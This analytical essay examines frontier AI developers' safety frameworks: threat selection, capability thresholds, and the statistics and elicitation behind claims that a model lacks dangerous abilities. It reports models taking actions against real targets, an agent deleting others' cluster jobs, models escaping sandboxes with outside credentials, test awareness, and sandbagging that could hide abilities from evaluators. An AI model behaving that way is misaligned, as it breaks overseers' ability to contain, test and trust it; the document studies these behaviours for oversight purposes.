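Anthropic's criteria do give some support to the exclusion. The Frontier Model Forum names the Morris Worm of 1988 and NotPetya of 2017 as precedents for catastrophic cyberattacks. NotPetya cost about $10 billion by a common estimate, but it hardly destabilised global systems. Experts interviewed for Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* thought several factors limited the risk of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled attacks for the time being.

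Cyberattacks also tend to come with warning signs. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses a year of Anthropic's investigations to map real attacks onto a standard database of attackers' techniques. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) tries to measure how much AI adds to the speed, scale and depth of attacks. A company that can watch a threat develop has less need to prepare for it without evidence. This work also suggests that Anthropic's reason for leaving cyberattacks out was not an inability to study them.

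The case for exclusion became much weaker in April 2026. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could, on its own, find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Largely for this reason, the company decided against a general release and gave the model to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's criteria allow for specific reasons to expect AI to break with history, and this capability looks like one.

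But a footnote in the model's system card states that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The same system card concludes that catastrophic risks "remain low". That conclusion covers the risks in the policy, which do not include cyberattacks. A reader who saw only the conclusion would therefore miss the main reason Anthropic held the model back.

Two months later, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law requiring developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic cited the thousands of serious vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found as evidence that such risks are not hypothetical. If offensive cyber operations belong on a legal list of catastrophic risks, they should arguably also get a rating in Anthropic's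 own reports.

In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no equivalent cybersecurity level. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

Cyberattacks affect Anthropic's ratings indirectly. The security blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) describes them as the biggest cause of change in Anthropic's report, which has no chapter on them. In July the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with internet access. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mainly because of these actions, Anthropic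 raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

The August ratings include a cyberattack that a model launches unprompted, but no threat model covers the same attack if a criminal directs the model to carry it out.

A threat model's definition can also exclude harms. In February, Anthropic's sabotage threat model included innocent mistakes by models in high-stakes settings, but Mowshowitz reports that the August version excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. He objects that OpenAI's troubles before the Hugging Face break-in mostly involved incidental harm. In a smaller case at Anthropic, an unmonitored agent deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. According to rud.is, Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If Anthropic is right, the deletion was an honest mistake, and the August definition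 would exclude a worse accident of the same kind.

### Are a few well-studied threats enough?

Anthropic argues that focusing on a few risks produces more robust safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin", and that these safeguards often carry over to other risks. Its blocking classifiers provide some evidence for this. Anthropic developed them mainly against chemical and biological weapons, and later released Claude Fable 5, which according to rud.is is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 with blocking classifiers that cover more ground. A brief chapter on every conceivable harm might have achieved less, and a rating with little analysis behind it could give false comfort.

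Mowshowitz rejected Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, and compared relying on a fixed list of threats to testing a machine learning system on its training data. If a developer lists eight dangers and designs a defence against each, its success against those eight is poor evidence that it could handle a ninth. That success would be better evidence if the developer had built its defences without knowing which dangers it would face.

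Low ratings for the threats a developer tracks don't rule out a much larger risk from one it leaves out. A developer might track four threats and correctly find that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year, for a combined risk of about 0.04%. It would publish the same four low ratings however dangerous an untracked threat was. If that threat has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, the total barely changes. If it has a 1 in 100 chance, the total is about 1.04%, and more than nine-tenths of the risk comes from the untracked threat.

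Requiring that a risk be measurable makes sense for a threshold, which is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. The requirement's main weakness is that it can leave out harms that lack good tests, even though a lack of tests is no evidence that a harm is unlikely. Deceptive behaviour is one example, because a model that is good at hiding its abilities would be hard to measure. OpenAI at least names sandbagging as a Research Category, so readers know that the company considers it a possible source of severe harm and is still working out how to test for it.

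Maynard calls risks that companies' safety systems are not organised to address "orphan risks". He identifies four filters that determine which risks stay in the frameworks companies write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Competitive cost is the most troubling, because it would mean that companies tend to drop risks that are expensive to manage while rivals ignore them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists it among its selection criteria, and there are other possible explanations for the pattern Maynard describes. Manipulation, for example, is both hard to measure and awkward for a company that sells a persuasive product, so a company could leave it out for either reason.

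Developers also differ in how they look for risks that are missing from their lists. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's 2025 framework provided for workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and for new assessments if they found any. Google DeepMind promised to keep looking for new risk domains. Anthropic's policy at the time did not specify a way to find new domains before deployment, although its adversarial testing and bug bounties might have found some.

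Developers could defend a short list more easily if they also published the harms they rejected and the criterion each one failed. Anthropic could then say whether it leaves out cyberattacks because it thinks the damage would be too small, because it expects enough warning, or because it prefers to address them elsewhere. Outsiders could check the first two reasons against evidence such as the Mythos Preview findings.

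## How a level of harm is turned into a capability threshold

After choosing which threats to track, a developer has to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Developers usually describe an ability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, and call for stronger safeguards once a model has it. They seldom set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

### Limits on abilities, risks and outcomes

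METR describes capability thresholds as levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and require new, robust safeguards. A risk threshold limits the danger itself. For example, a developer might decide that a model must not add more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

With an outcome-based threshold, the developer starts from a harmful result and judges whether releasing the model in a particular way would make that result possible. Meta used this approach in June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum. It rated a model Moderate, High or Critical by the model's potential to enable a catastrophic scenario, taking into account how Meta planned to release it. A model might be acceptable on Meta's own servers but not as a free download, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Meta still needed to describe abilities,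 and it looked for those that an attacker could not do without, such as a doctoral-level command of biology.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that developers first set a risk threshold, use it to help set a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on the capability threshold to make decisions. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, and they think regulators should ultimately set them.

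The main reason to set limits on abilities is that a developer can test them before release. It can test whether a model gives good advice about growing a virus, but not how many terrorist groups will try to grow one next year. The Forum also points out that AI frameworks focus more on deliberate misuse than aviation safety does. Attackers change their methods when something blocks them, so even a good record of past attacks would be an unreliable guide to future ones.

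Companies may also prefer capability thresholds because publishing a risk threshold would require them to say how many expected deaths they were willing to accept. The Forum argues that companies should not settle this question alone, and that it needs public debate. A company that uses a capability threshold still accepts whatever risk comes from models just below it.

### From expected deaths to an ability

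The derivation that Koessler and her colleagues have in mind is easiest to follow with numbers. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 10 groups a year try to release a deadly pathogen, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a success kills a million people. The expected toll is:

10 × 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year

If a model gives every group fivefold uplift, each group's chance of success rises to 1 in 2,000. Expected deaths rise to 5,000 a year, 4,000 of them due to the model.

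To get a threshold, a developer runs the calculation backwards. If a regulator decides that a model may add at most 500 expected deaths a year, the model may raise the toll from 1,000 to 1,500, so the most uplift it may give is 1.5 times. In general, the largest acceptable uplift is:

u = 1 + L / (N × s × D)

Here L is the limit on added deaths, N is the number of attempts, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, and D is the number of deaths per successful attempt. The next table keeps the limit at 500 deaths and changes one other figure at a time.

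| Assumption | Expected deaths a year without the model | Largest acceptable uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,000 | 1.5 times |
| 1 attempt a year instead of 10 | 100 | 6 times |
| 10,000 deaths per success instead of a million | 10 | 51 times |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of success instead of 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.05 times |

Well-informed people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about any of these inputs. That is enough to turn a rule that forbids almost any help into one that allows a great deal. The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't affect how many groups try. If groups became five times as likely to succeed and twice as many tried as a result, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths rather than 5,000.

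The developer then has to work out which ability would give that much uplift. Suppose an attack requires the group to find a suitable design (a 4 in 5 chance), produce the pathogen (1 in 100) and release it effectively (1 in 80). Multiplying these chances gives the original 1 in 10,000. A model that made finding a design certain would multiply the group's chances by only 1.25, which is within the limit of 1.5. A model that raised the chance of producing the pathogen to 1 in 20 would give the full fivefold uplift. The capability threshold should therefore describe help with production, and a model could be very good at design without reaching it.

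Developers seem to reason about bottlenecks like this. Google DeepMind says it traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then looks for the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to the scarce expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to making them. But the public documents rarely give the numbers. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control, but none of the framework's risk tiers includes a probability or a number of attempts. A reader therefore can't tell whether a model just below a threshold multiplies an attacker's chance of success by 1.5 or by 50.

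Uplift also depends on what the developer compares the model with. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons appears to be a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Suppose a novice's chance of success is 1 in 10,000 with a search engine, 2 in 10,000 with a 2023 model and 3 in 10,000 with a new model. The new model triples the chance compared with the search engine, but raises it only 1.5 times compared with the 2023 model, so a developer with a later baseline can report a smaller effect from the same model.

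### Biological and chemical weapons

An AI system meets Anthropic's threshold for known chemical or biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and deploy weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model meets the "High" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

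OpenAI's threshold sounds much like Anthropic's but refers only to creating the threat. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but could not help spread it would meet OpenAI's threshold. It might not meet Anthropic's, which, read literally, requires help with both.

Google DeepMind has a critical level called "CBRN uplift level 1", which also covers radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches this level if it gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Of the three, this comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers directly to expected harm, and it would be one if Google DeepMind said how much harm. Google DeepMind's lower, tracked level applies when a model gives the same actors enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

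OpenAI and Anthropic both have a second threshold for more advanced weapons. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in two ways:

- It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US government's most dangerous class.
- It can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

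A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19. The footnotes describe the user as a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programmes. The model would let this team do everything from designing the agent to dispersing it, without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

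Suppose one of those few hundred specialists tries to build a weapon and succeeds only with a model's help. OpenAI's threshold seems to cover this case, because the model has enabled an expert. Anthropic's doesn't clearly cover it, because the model has assisted a specialist rather than replaced one.

### Cyberattacks and manipulation

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It might do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

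A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) without human intervention. The exploits must cover all severity levels and work in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

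OpenAI's thresholds at least describe tasks, but a model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level for cyberattacks if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to produce additional expected harm at severe scale. This is close to circular, because uplift is sufficient if it leads to severe harm. The definition also doesn't help a tester recognise such a model beforehand.

Google DeepMind also has a critical level for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, and the expected harm is again severe. OpenAI's governance framework has tiers for cyber and weapons but only a short note on manipulation, where OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

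### Automated research

Most of the numbers in developers' capability thresholds are in the thresholds for automated AI research. Developers worry that AI will replace their researchers, and also that it will make AI progress much faster, perhaps without replacing anyone.

| Threshold | Ability to do researchers' work | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Replaces all its research scientists and research engineers, at up to 5 times the cost | Double the baseline rate |
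| OpenAI, High | Equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation's improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | None stated | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
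| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Fully automates the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | None stated |

Where a row has an entry in both columns, either one is enough.

Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as making as much progress in one year as would take two years at the baseline rate. In its example, a developer uses 3 times as much computing power each year and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold scale-up. Two years at this rate would give 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so doubling the rate means reaching something like 81-fold in a single year, rather than 18-fold.

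Anthropic compares the rate of progress with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before such contributions. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that doubled its progress purely by buying more chips would not meet the threshold. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

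OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. Its example is a generational improvement in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace, a fivefold speedup. If AI tripled the pace of progress at both companies, Anthropic would probably have met its threshold, while OpenAI would still be below the speed in its example. OpenAI's response is also stricter, since a Critical rating triggers its rule about halting development. Its High threshold for AI research requires only stronger security.

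Whether a model meets a threshold also depends on cost. Suppose a company's researchers cost $1 billion a year and a model could do all their work for $5 billion. The model would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's, which requires roughly comparable costs. A model that cost $6 billion would meet neither, but it could meet Anthropic's a few months later just because computing became cheaper.

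### Thresholds that depend on how people use a model

Anthropic's fourth threshold concerns misaligned models in high-stakes settings. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on their own. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

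Heavy reliance and extensive access describe how an organisation uses a model. A company could therefore cross this threshold with a model it had tested months earlier, just by giving the model more access to its systems. The crossing is easy to miss because it can happen without a release or a new test. The column heading in Anthropic's policy reflects this dependence on use by referring to a "capability or usage threshold".

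Google DeepMind defines its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness by a model's abilities. A model reaches it if it can learn enough about its surroundings, and get around basic oversight well enough, that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. The company defines the level assuming no additional safeguards, so greater use of the model would not by itself trigger it.

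OpenAI has tiers for loss of control in its governance framework, although it calls them exploratory apart from the parts about self-improvement. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. One defining feature of the top tier is that monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control, so a tester would struggle to confirm that a model had reached it.

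### How much the wording leaves to judgement

Whether a model crosses these thresholds depends heavily on how the developer interprets "significantly" and "meaningful." If a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it has doubled the chance, which sounds significant, but it has added only one-hundredth of a percentage point, and the novice will still almost certainly fail. In the earlier example, this small change would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. A developer that preferred not to cross a threshold could honestly call the help insignificant based on the novice's chances.

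The terms "plausible" and "cannot rule out" put the burden of proof on the developer instead. A sceptic only has to show that sabotage by the model is a reasonable possibility, not prove that the model could carry it out. These terms are also vague, since one person might call a 5% chance plausible and another might want 30%, but the vagueness is less helpful to a company that wants to find its model safe.

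Some disputes are about the wording of a threshold's requirements. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), safety experts claimed in February that OpenAI had failed to apply required safeguards against misalignment to GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High cyber rating. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown such autonomy.

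The experts' reading fits the framework better. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in a column that explains the risks. The safeguards column next to it calls for protection against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI could argue that the safeguards address the risks beside them, so the condition carries over. But long-range autonomy is one of OpenAI's Research Categories, for which it is still developing tests. On OpenAI's reading, whether it had to apply a safeguard depended on an ability it had no established way to measure yet. Fortune notes that the models in the Hugging Face break-in reportedly ran independently for days, which would seem to count as long-range autonomy.

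Even a threshold that describes a task can be hard to apply. The Critical cyber threshold requires exploits "without human intervention", but when OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* why Astra had met it, the company described a model that works without a person guiding each step. A model that needed a human to correct it once an hour would fit this description but arguably not meet the threshold as originally worded.

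OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical in November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. These figures cover only two pieces of software, though, and the threshold's "many" systems could mean more than two. They also don't show how much the researchers helped. OpenAI chose the higher rating, but a less cautious developer could have used the same wording to defend a lower one.

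Developers are fairly open about how imprecise their thresholds are. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Anthropic says it can't yet give highly specific details in advance about which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. This uncertainty is a reasonable defence of loose wording, since a precise rule written too early may describe the wrong danger, but it is a weaker defence of leaving the interpretation to the company. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of that framework, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

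A developer can narrow a vague phrase without claiming to know a probability, as Anthropic does in its footnotes on novel weapons. "World-leading specialists" could mean almost anyone with a good publication record, but Anthropic adds "e.g., hundreds", which rules out most of them. OpenAI could similarly narrow "meaningful" by describing a novice who would fail with the tools of 2021 but succeed with the model, and stating how often that would have to happen.

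### When a number measures the wrong thing

A numerical threshold removes some of this discretion, but it only helps if the number reflects the danger. One of xAI's release criteria in the August 2025 version of its Risk Management Framework was that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with access to the model can check this. But a model that lied 40% of the time would pass, and the score gives little indication of whether its lies could hurt anyone.

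xAI also required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which include requests for help with weapons. This is closer to the danger, although it measures the model's safeguards rather than its abilities. It also treats one answer as much like another. An attacker who can rephrase a question 20 times would get at least one answer about 64% of the time if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working. A single answer about the hardest step in making a weapon could matter more than a hundred about the easy ones.

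Anthropic's doubling threshold is much better thought out, but applying it still caused problems. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

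The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 is well inside this range. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but consider it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These views are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, and the danger does not jump when a model reaches 2.

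It is also unclear whether benchmark scores are the right measure, because they mostly reflect well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. Other measures give very different answers. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. By that estimate, Anthropic would easily have crossed a threshold defined as a doubling of researchers' productivity. It explicitly rejected that definition because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. The gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests it was right to do so, although people are not very good at estimating their own productivity.

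Anthropic also has to compare its progress with a baseline, the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Nobody can observe that rate because the company uses AI, so two careful analysts could agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about whether the rate of progress had doubled.

Three months after the August report, Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which the company based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if Anthropic will "observe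 or expect" a doubling. Including expectations is reasonable because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, so a company that waited for proof would act too late.

But a threshold based on expectations depends on forecasts, and Zinner points out that Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Outsiders know that the company expects acceleration by a factor of at least two, but they cannot check the estimate behind it.

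Anthropic's commitment to a factor of two was still useful because it let METR compare the company's public claim with its own data and identify where the claim was misleading. This would have been much harder if the policy had referred only to "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic could have kept this advantage and avoided most of the false precision by publishing its central estimate with a range, and stating in advance how likely a doubling had to be before it would treat the threshold as met. The policy's existing suggestion to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger less demanding safeguards would also help.

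## How tests are used to place a model below a threshold

To place a model below a capability threshold, a developer has to show that the model can't do something. This is harder than showing that it can, which takes only one clear success. The developer has to rely on the model's failures as evidence, and a model can fail for many reasons besides a lack of ability.

### The argument from inability

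Developers usually reason as follows:

1. Anyone who carries out the dangerous task needs certain skills.
2. A test measures those skills.
3. The testers did what they could to help the model succeed, and it still failed.
4. The model therefore lacks the skills and is below the threshold.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well or on its safeguards working. A model that can't help design a pathogen still can't after a criminal steals it and removes its filters. But the conclusion is justified only if every step of the argument is correct.

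Anthropic used the argument in April 2026 to conclude that Claude Mythos Preview fell below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. To find out whether the model could match a top research team, Anthropic had experts probe it and compare it with human specialists of varying ability. It also ran a trial in which people with biology PhDs tried to construct catastrophic scenarios. None produced a plan without critical flaws, and neither did a model working alone with software tools. The experts noted that the model tended to over-engineer its designs and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

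On another test, the model nearly matched leading human experts at designing biological sequences. Anthropic still placed it below the threshold because of its weak strategic judgement and open-ended scientific reasoning. That reasoning is sound if the teams that might build a weapon also lack judgement. But if a team has a good lead scientist and nobody who can design sequences, the model could do the design work. Anthropic concedes that it is uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise.

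For a low score to be reassuring, the test must also be at least as easy as the real task in every way that matters. Writing a plan is easier than the task because it leaves out hands-on laboratory skill and the difficulty of getting materials, both of which Anthropic calls hard to quantify. A model that can't write a workable plan presumably can't guide someone through carrying one out. But testing a model without a user can make the test harder than the task. If the model always goes wrong at the same point, it scores zero, yet a user who could spot and correct that one mistake might finish the task with its help.

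### How much a run of failures can rule out

A model that fails a task ten times in a row may still have a true success rate well above zero. If it had a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it would fail all ten about 35% of the time.

If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, a value of p is ruled out if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

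p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A 3% success rate could still be dangerous, because attackers can try again. If an attacker made 50 independent attempts and could tell when one had worked, the chance of at least one success would be 78%. For a pandemic-scale harm, a developer might want to exclude a success rate of even 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 attempts with no successes. That many attempts is feasible in an automated test but not in a trial with human participants.

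The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose a developer asks a model 10 questions, 10 times each, and the model always gives the same answer to the same question. The developer then has 10 trials rather than 100, and the bound is 26% rather than 3%.

The bound covers only the task tested. If a model fails 30,000 times to design one virus, the statistics don't show how it would do with a different one. To extend the result, someone has to argue from biology that other viruses are at least as hard to design.

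### A laboratory trial with novices

Most tests of biological ability are done on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) came closer to measuring uplift directly. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to perform laboratory tasks representing the work of producing a virus, either with AI models or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

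This is weak evidence that AI is no help or a hindrance. The percentages work out to four successes among 77 people in the AI group and five among 76 in the other group, so one more success in the AI group would have nearly closed the gap. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The result is therefore compatible with AI models cutting a novice's chances of success by four-fifths or nearly tripling them.

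A later estimate, which pooled the individual tasks to make fuller use of the data, put the uplift at 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that AI helped somewhat, but the interval includes both 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling), so the trial neither shows uplift nor rules out a doubling. In the hypothetical example from the discussion of thresholds, a regulator could accept uplift of up to 1.5 times. That regulator couldn't tell from the trial whether the models were above or below the limit.

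A larger trial would help, but it would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Training, supervising and providing laboratory space for that many novices would be difficult.

The bigger limitation now is that the models date from mid-2025. Developers had released more capable ones by the time the results came out in February 2026, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview improved people's performance in a trial where they developed a protocol for a challenging virus that was already in the published literature. But a protocol is a set of instructions, and most of Hong's participants found it very hard to follow one at the bench.

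### Bringing out what a model can do

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability during testing, and a developer that does too little of it can underestimate what the model can do. In 2024, looking back on the first year of its policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. One was best-of-N, in which the model tries several times and the tester keeps the best answer. Another was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. Anthropic considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low.

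Simple techniques like these can greatly change a result. A model that solves a problem on 10% of its attempts has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20, so it would probably fail if a tester recorded one attempt and succeed if the tester kept the best of 20.

A model's test results also depend on the software around it. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research measured how much faster a model could make a program run. According to the LessWrong commentary *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speedup with one experimental scaffold (a program that gives a model tools and organises its work). Anthropic had set the threshold for the task at 100-fold and associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. Testers can't rule out a similar gain from the next scaffold.

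Anthropic's methods have improved since 2024. For Mythos Preview's automated biology tests, Anthropic gave the model specialised tools, studied its failures and rewrote the prompts to address them. It also tested a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal would otherwise look like inability. It then reported the highest score from any version. The slower trials with people used an earlier snapshot of the model, and Anthropic relied on the automated scores to argue that the snapshot was about as capable as the final version.

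Even so, Anthropic disclosed that late in the process it had discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model, and that it wasn't confident it had found them all. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but the admission makes "the model failed despite strong elicitation" a weaker premise than it sounds, because testers can only vouch for the techniques they knew about and applied correctly.

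A finding that a model can't do something also goes out of date. Once the model is public, some of its thousands of users will find ways to get more out of it that the testers missed. An early version of Anthropic's policy tried to allow for growth in capability by calling for tests to leave a sixfold "scaling buffer" before the danger point. In 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence.

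### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic investigated this in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal patterns associated with the idea of being evaluated. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while other results changed little. He agrees with Anthropic that awareness of testing wasn't distorting the results much, but adds "Yet", which suggests he thinks this could change.

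Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to keep a model contained). A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Some of the improvement could come from Mythos 5.2 suspecting a trap, but probably not all of it, because Claude Opus 5.5 voiced such suspicions less often and still used outside credentials or files in only 3.3% of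 scenarios.

That test measures what a model chooses to do, but the argument from inability depends on what it can do. The worry there is sandbagging, where a model fails a test on purpose. If a model could do this without anyone noticing, none of its failures would be evidence of inability.

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. This is itself an argument from inability, and it is circular, because a model that is good at hiding its abilities could also hide its skill at deception. The circularity is less worrying when models improve gradually, because testers have seen weaker models fail in similar ways, and a model that suddenly did worse than its predecessor would stand out.

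Mythos Preview did worse than two earlier models on one biology test, which measures whether a model can evade the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It matched or beat them on the rest. One low score is probably a quirk of the model or the test, but a pattern of low scores only on dangerous tasks would be hard to explain innocently.

Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that its models may be aware of testing more often, and may have stronger covert abilities, than the company believes.

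### Why easy tests are useful, and why they run out

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Saturation especially weakens the argument from inability because the easiest tests saturate first, and failing an easy test is the strongest evidence of inability.

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. It can give the model an easy test of a basic skill that the dangerous task requires, or a hard test that resembles the task itself. The pass rates in this example are invented.

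| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a dangerous model passes | 99% | 60% |
| Chance that a harmless model passes | 60% | 5% |
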